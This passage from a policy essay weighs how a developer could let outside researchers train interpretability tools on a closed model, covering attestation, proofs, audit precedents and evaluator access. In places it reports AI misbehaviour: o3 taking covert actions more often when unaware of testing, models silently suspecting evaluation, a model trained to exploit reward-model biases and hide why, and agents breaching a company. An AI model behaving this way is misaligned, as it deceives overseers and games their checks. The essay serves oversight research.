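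As Xia and colleagues explain, the developer first commits to the weights with a short code, much as it would commit to a set of activations. It then rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of these calculations are matrix products, in which every entry is a long sum. The verifier checks these sums with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a simple polynomial, and the remaining problem shrinks by half. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly fail the checks. For functions that are not simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the developer proves that every input and output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

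A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. For a proof of LoRA fine-tuning, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per training step, and less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof of the whole run. Another system that Xia and colleagues review needs two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Both systems prove changes only to a small adapter. Proving full training is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that took about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network.

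A dictionary is much simpler than a language model, but a complete proof would also have to cover the harvest, in which the whole model processes 3 billion tokens. One older system took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters, while a newer one, Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion. Even at the newer speed, proving the harvest would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, or 33 times as long as the harvest.

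Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted.

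The same approach would work for a dictionary. The developer could commit to the model and the dictionary, then prove L0, explained variance or the raw prediction errors on passages the researcher chooses. This would rule out invented scores with a modest amount of computation, but it would not show which text the developer had trained the dictionary on, for how long or with which seed.

| Method | What the researcher has to trust | Estimated extra computing for the example job |
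|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Intel, Nvidia and whoever controls the machines | Up to about 120 GPU-hours |
| Proof of the whole harvest | The cryptography | 16,000 GPU-hours at the newer speed, 330,000 at the older |
| Proof of the dictionary's training | The cryptography | 12,000 GPU-hours, if proving takes 1,000 times as long as training |
| Proof of a score on 100 passages | The cryptography | About 4 GPU-hours for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model |

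These estimates are rough, partly because Kimi K2 Thinking has far more weights to commit to than the models in the tests. Proofs have two other drawbacks for closed models. In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor knows the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, and the copy's activations may differ slightly from those of the model in use.

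For now, attested hardware is the only one of these methods that could cover an entire job with tolerable overhead. Neither attestation nor proof would show how many other runs the developer had discarded, so researchers would still need fixed seeds and a log of every job.

### Is it the model that the public uses?

Attestation and cryptographic proof can show which computation ran, but they don't necessarily show that it ran on the model the public uses. A report might confirm that the developer trained a dictionary on weights with a certain hash. If nobody outside knows the public model's hash, the developer could have used an older version or one it had prepared for inspection.

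The developer can close this gap by attesting the public service too. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how to chain reports. One report shows that fine-tuning produced a model with a certain hash, and another shows that a model with the same hash gave a particular answer. Similarly, a dictionary job's report could give the hash of the model's weights, and the public service could supply reports with the same hash for its answers to ordinary users.

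This would require the developer to serve the model from protected hardware all the time. Asad and Grunseid's figure of about 3% overhead suggests that this would be practical for a well-configured service, though unsuitable software can raise the overhead to 30–40%. Reporting on a single answer is slow because the program has to hash the whole model first. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, measurement added 4–11% to the running time of a 50-prompt session. A developer could hash the weights once when a server starts and refer to that result afterwards.

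Without an attested service, researchers could compare behaviour. During the dictionary job, the developer would also run the model on several hundred prompts chosen by the researchers and report the answers. The researchers would then send the same prompts through the public interface. Consistent differences would suggest a different model, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that the model was the same, because two versions can behave alike on most prompts. The researchers should keep the prompts secret until the developer has committed to the weights.

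### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Social scientists have already tried having a company run their analyses of its own product. In 2020, Meta and a group of academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose the 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The academics had the final say over research design and interpretation, and Meta's staff ran the analyses on data that the academics could not see.

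The academics took no money from Meta and declined to become temporary employees. This protected their independence but meant they could not access the raw data, Times Higher Education reported. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Meta described them in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

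Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and did 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", and he did not consider it a model for future collaborations.

Wagner explained why in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta paid for the research, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new changes to the feed. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, academics asked for data on who followed whom and understood that they could not have it. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher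 mentioned that some network data had been available. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

However, several of the researchers, and Wagner himself, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided almost all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged one of the studies in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The study had compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with one that showed the newest posts first, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the content in the ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that the study had not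 reported them. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures.

Their estimate is uncertain because it does not cover exactly the same period as the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The details of most of the changes are still secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) uses a leaked congressional memo to describe 12 of them. Meta withdrew several in late November or early December, before the experiment ended, and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6.

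Meta replied that it had been open about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The study's authors said they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They said their paper had acknowledged the effect a different algorithm might have, and that their overall conclusions stood. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The journal *Science* published an editorial on the dispute, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said the study did not need a correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

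This dispute arose because the system under study changed, and it could have arisen even if Meta's staff had run every analysis exactly as the academics specified. Rerunning the code or attesting the hardware would not have prevented it. A dictionary study could have the same problem if the developer updated the model or its hidden instructions between two harvests. The agreement should require the developer to report every such change during a study, whether or not a researcher asks.

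A developer could usefully adopt two features of the Meta project: the academics' control over their conclusions and an observer with wide access. But the project depended on Meta's continued willingness. US Senator Edward Markey noted in a letter to the company that it was not running a similar project for the 2024 election.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, gives outsiders stronger protection against selective reporting. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners set it up in 2020 to study Covid-19 using the records of family doctors' patients in England. Researchers never see these records. They write their code on dummy data with the same format, and the platform runs it on the real records, which stay in the secure systems that already hold them. The code and a log of the jobs that have run are public. Before releasing tables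 and charts, trained staff check them for anything that might identify a patient.

Most of this would carry over to dictionaries. An open model could replace the dummy data, and would be more useful because it has real features to study, whereas dummy records contain no real medical findings. A public log would list every specification, including those for jobs that failed or never led to a paper. Readers could then find out if a developer refused to return an awkward result, or if a researcher tried 40 settings and published one.

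Checks before release would work less well for dictionaries. A person can scan a table of patient numbers for groups that are too small, but can't read through the 940 million numbers in a dictionary. OpenSAFELY's approach therefore suits jobs that return only scores. For whole dictionaries, the developer would have to rely on a fixed menu and limits on what it returns.

OpenSAFELY's staff also have no product to defend when a study finds a drug harmful, whereas a developer would be running studies of its own model. An independent body could receive the specifications, keep the public log, choose jobs for inspection and approve any refusal to release a result, while the developer supplied the model and the machines.

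## Is the service worth building, given its cost and the doubts about sparse dictionaries?

Throughout 2026, outside evaluators called for deeper access to closed models, and a dictionary service would give them some of it. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic both trained very large dictionaries and have since changed their research priorities. A developer might reasonably worry about building a service for a method that the field is moving away from.

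### The demand for deeper access

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the auditing institute AVERI set out their demands in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Their main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A joint project with OpenAI found that the model o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases. The rate rose to 24.2% when researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a possible test.

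Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's staff examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model suspected a test without writing it down, while it wrote down such a suspicion in 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness. It also wants outsiders to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. A service that trains sparse dictionaries to outsiders' specifications could be such an alternative for some purposes.

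Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | A limited view of internals, with substantial information | A large rise in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
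| AL3 | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

A dictionary service would fit AL2 best, since researchers would learn about the model's internals without controlling the model. Charnock and colleagues add that AL3 might also be suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support the deeper methods. A training job that keeps activations on the developer's machines is such a tool.

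### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can sign the Code to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models. According to Apollo Research, the Code's provision on "adequate access" for in-house evaluators includes activations, gradients and the scores behind a model's token probabilities, "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues report that the Code also calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. This gives outside evaluators no clear right to activations. Both provisions concern people who evaluate a model's risks for its developer, so they would not help an academic who wants a dictionary for basic research.

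A submitted-job service would probably not satisfy the Code by itself. In-house evaluators need to examine the model on particular test transcripts, which a dictionary allows only if they can also run it on new activations. For outside evaluators, the service could plausibly form part of appropriate access if it let them read features on their own transcripts, but scores alone would hardly qualify.

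Timing is another obstacle. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the batched tuning schedule described earlier takes ten and a half days, so evaluators with that little time could use a dictionary before release only if the developer had already trained it. The service would suit slower research on models that are already in use.

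### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research has since gone further and called for evaluators who work inside the company with the access of an employee (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

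Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's role is the closest to a dictionary service, because its researchers will use their own interpretability tools to study OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

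Critics say the agreements fall short of the promise. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, but that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

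The law may eventually go further. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that US lawmakers adopt rules that include evaluators with employee-like access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

An embedded team with its own interpretability tools has little need for a job service. It can ask staff questions, change its plans after looking at a feature, and study versions of the model that are never released. But each team takes up office space and staff time, so a developer can host only a few. A service with published terms could take specifications from hundreds of researchers, including those no developer would host. The case for the service is therefore stronger in scientific research than in checking whether a model is safe to release.

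### What the service would cost the developer

Computing would be a small part of the service's cost. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour and the earlier estimate of 488 GPU-hours per job, 100 jobs a year would cost about $146,000, or about $18,000 if they shared ten harvests. Either amount is probably less than the developer would spend on one experienced engineer.

Staff would cost more, because someone has to review new dictionary types, answer researchers' questions and investigate failed jobs. A public interface also needs maintenance for as long as people depend on it, and each new model version requires new harvests and tests. A fixed menu of dictionary types would at least keep security reviews rare.

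The risks of disclosure are harder to quantify. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, sort the risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. Training a dictionary from a menu of options largely avoids model manipulation, because it never changes the model. Safety bypass becomes a concern mainly if the interface allows steering. Persistent access is unavoidable if the developer returns the dictionary, because the researcher permanently keeps it and whatever its weights disclose.

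The developer also risks embarrassment if outsiders find something alarming in its model, so it might be tempted to offer scores and withhold anything that would let researchers name a feature. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has a useful safeguard against this. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team can publicly explain the limits on its work.

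In return, the developer would get research without having to staff it, and some credibility with regulators and customers. Political pressure also matters. OpenAI, for example, linked its embedded assessments to commitments it had made under a White House accord. None of this produces much revenue, so a developer would probably build the service only if it valued outside research or expected the law to require something similar.

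### Why researchers have lost confidence in dictionaries

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers that used dictionary features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. A linear probe learns one direction from labelled activations, while a classifier that uses a dictionary has only the information the dictionary kept. The dictionary may have no single feature that matches the property of interest.

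In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on AI safety, with measurable tests of progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Outsiders could not have done that work because it required access to the internals of a closed model.

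Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, but that the wider field is starting to feel exciting again.

A newer objection is that researchers may not need a second network. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a model's own neurons, the units inside its MLPs, are mostly understandable. He thinks the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work in which Goodfire removed the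 weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

If Cammarata is right, an outsider could study a closed model using a catalogue of the passages that activate each neuron, with no dictionary to train or tune. But his evidence comes from models that researchers can inspect, and it has had a mixed reception. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work important but says that the figures behind a widely repeated jump in interpretable neurons, from 1.7% to 90%, are not comparable.

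### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a more direct competitor. It has the same aim as a sparse autoencoder, to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two parts. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor (AR) reads only z and tries to recover h:

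z = AV(h), ĥ = AR(z), loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both parts start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Training has two stages:

1. Another model writes summaries of many text snippets. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This typically brings explained variance to 0.3–0.4.
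2. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor recovers h most accurately. The reconstructor improves at the same time by ordinary regression. Explained variance reaches 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to make sense to people. The researchers rely on the first stage, plus a penalty for drifting from it, to keep them readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

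They then ran an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

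Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The researchers behind these results trained their dictionary on generic text, whereas agents in earlier work succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the misbehaving model. An outsider who specified generic web text such as FineWeb would have the same disadvantage as the researchers, and would not know which text to ask for instead. To help outsiders find hidden problems, a developer would have to offer its own training mix, including data from the later stages of training.

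The NLA's advantage was limited. Its agents lost at least 85% of these games, and they did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. The NLA also started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had absorbed the invented documents even though its own training text left them out. And its explanations contain false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it.

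Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully explaining models' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving tractable and already supports some of Anthropic's monitoring, though it is not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

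This makes it less likely that dictionaries can explain a model completely. It also strengthens the general case for giving outsiders access to activations, since those who can read only outputs will miss more and more.

### Why some researchers still train them

A dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe finds only what someone has labelled. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers used their GPT-4o dictionary to investigate why fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad answers had made the model misbehave much more widely. They traced the change to a few features that resembled personas.

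NLAs can also reveal unexpected concepts, but their explanations need checking, and Anthropic's researchers have used dictionary features to check them. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributes to an output. It showed a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

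Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder performs a simple operation on the activation, so it has less room than an NLA to add information that isn't there. It is also much faster. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. The researchers consider NLAs impractical for much longer transcripts, but think dictionaries or probes might be able to cover every token of a model's training run.

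New dictionaries continue to appear. Goodfire used its dictionary for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking to steer the model's reasoning while it was working on a problem. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), which announced that the website Neuronpedia was hosting NLAs for open models, also announced more sparse autoencoders. Several researchers behind Google DeepMind's change of direction also worked on *Gemma Scope 2*.

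Sparse dictionaries are no longer the method most likely to explain a whole model, but they are still useful for exploring one and for checking the results of other tools. These uses justify offering dictionaries, but not building a whole service around them.

### A tool that the developer could train but not return

An outsider would have good reasons to specify how an NLA is trained. In the auditing game, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not. The choice of text, the training length and the prompt for the first-stage summaries may also affect what the explanations mention.

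The developer of a closed model could not give outside researchers the trained verbaliser or reconstructor. The verbaliser is a complete language model with the developer's architecture and slightly altered weights, and the reconstructor contains much of the same model, so releasing either would come close to publishing the original. A secret rotation would not help, because a rotated copy works just as well. The developer could start from an open model instead, but that might weaken the tool, because a copy of the model under study already has some of that model's knowledge.

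The developer would have to keep the NLA and return explanations of transcripts that researchers submit. It could also report explained variance and let researchers edit an explanation, then steer the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, and the model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

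Training an NLA would also take more compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That is more than the whole example dictionary job, which is for a model with about 37 times as many parameters. A developer could train a few NLAs for each model but not one for every researcher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. If that holds up, one NLA could serve several versions.

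### A service for several kinds of job

Most of the work in a dictionary service goes into collecting activations, isolating jobs and controlling what data leaves the developer's systems. Other methods need the same infrastructure, so supporting them would add little cost and would protect the developer's investment if dictionaries fell out of use.

| Job | What the researcher submits | What the developer could return | Main drawback |
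|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled texts and a hook point | Accuracy on new texts | Finds only what the researcher has labelled |
| Dictionary | Full specification | Scores, weights or an interface | Many features change with the seed |
| Neuron catalogue | Text and a choice of layers | Passages that activate each neuron | Little evidence from closed models |
| NLA | Layer, text and training settings | Explanations of submitted transcripts | Slow, and some details are false |

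Probes would be the obvious place to start. Collecting activations for 10,000 labelled passages of 1,024 tokens would take about 12 minutes at Goodfire's speed, or 1.6 GPU-hours. The developer should return a probe's accuracy and keep its weights, even though they are far smaller than a dictionary's. In its simplest form, a probe is the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts:

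w = x̄₁ − x̄₂

If each set contains only one passage, w is the exact difference between two activations. Requiring large sets would not solve the problem, because a researcher could submit two jobs that differ by one passage and subtract the results.

A dictionary-only service would be hard to justify in December 2026. It would give researchers control over a method whose practical advantage is in doubt, and many of them would rather use a good dictionary than tune one. A developer with a small budget would do more good by opening an interface to the dictionaries and NLAs it already has and accepting probe jobs. Once the shared harvests exist, it could add custom dictionaries at little extra cost for researchers who need a particular text, layer or set of seeds.
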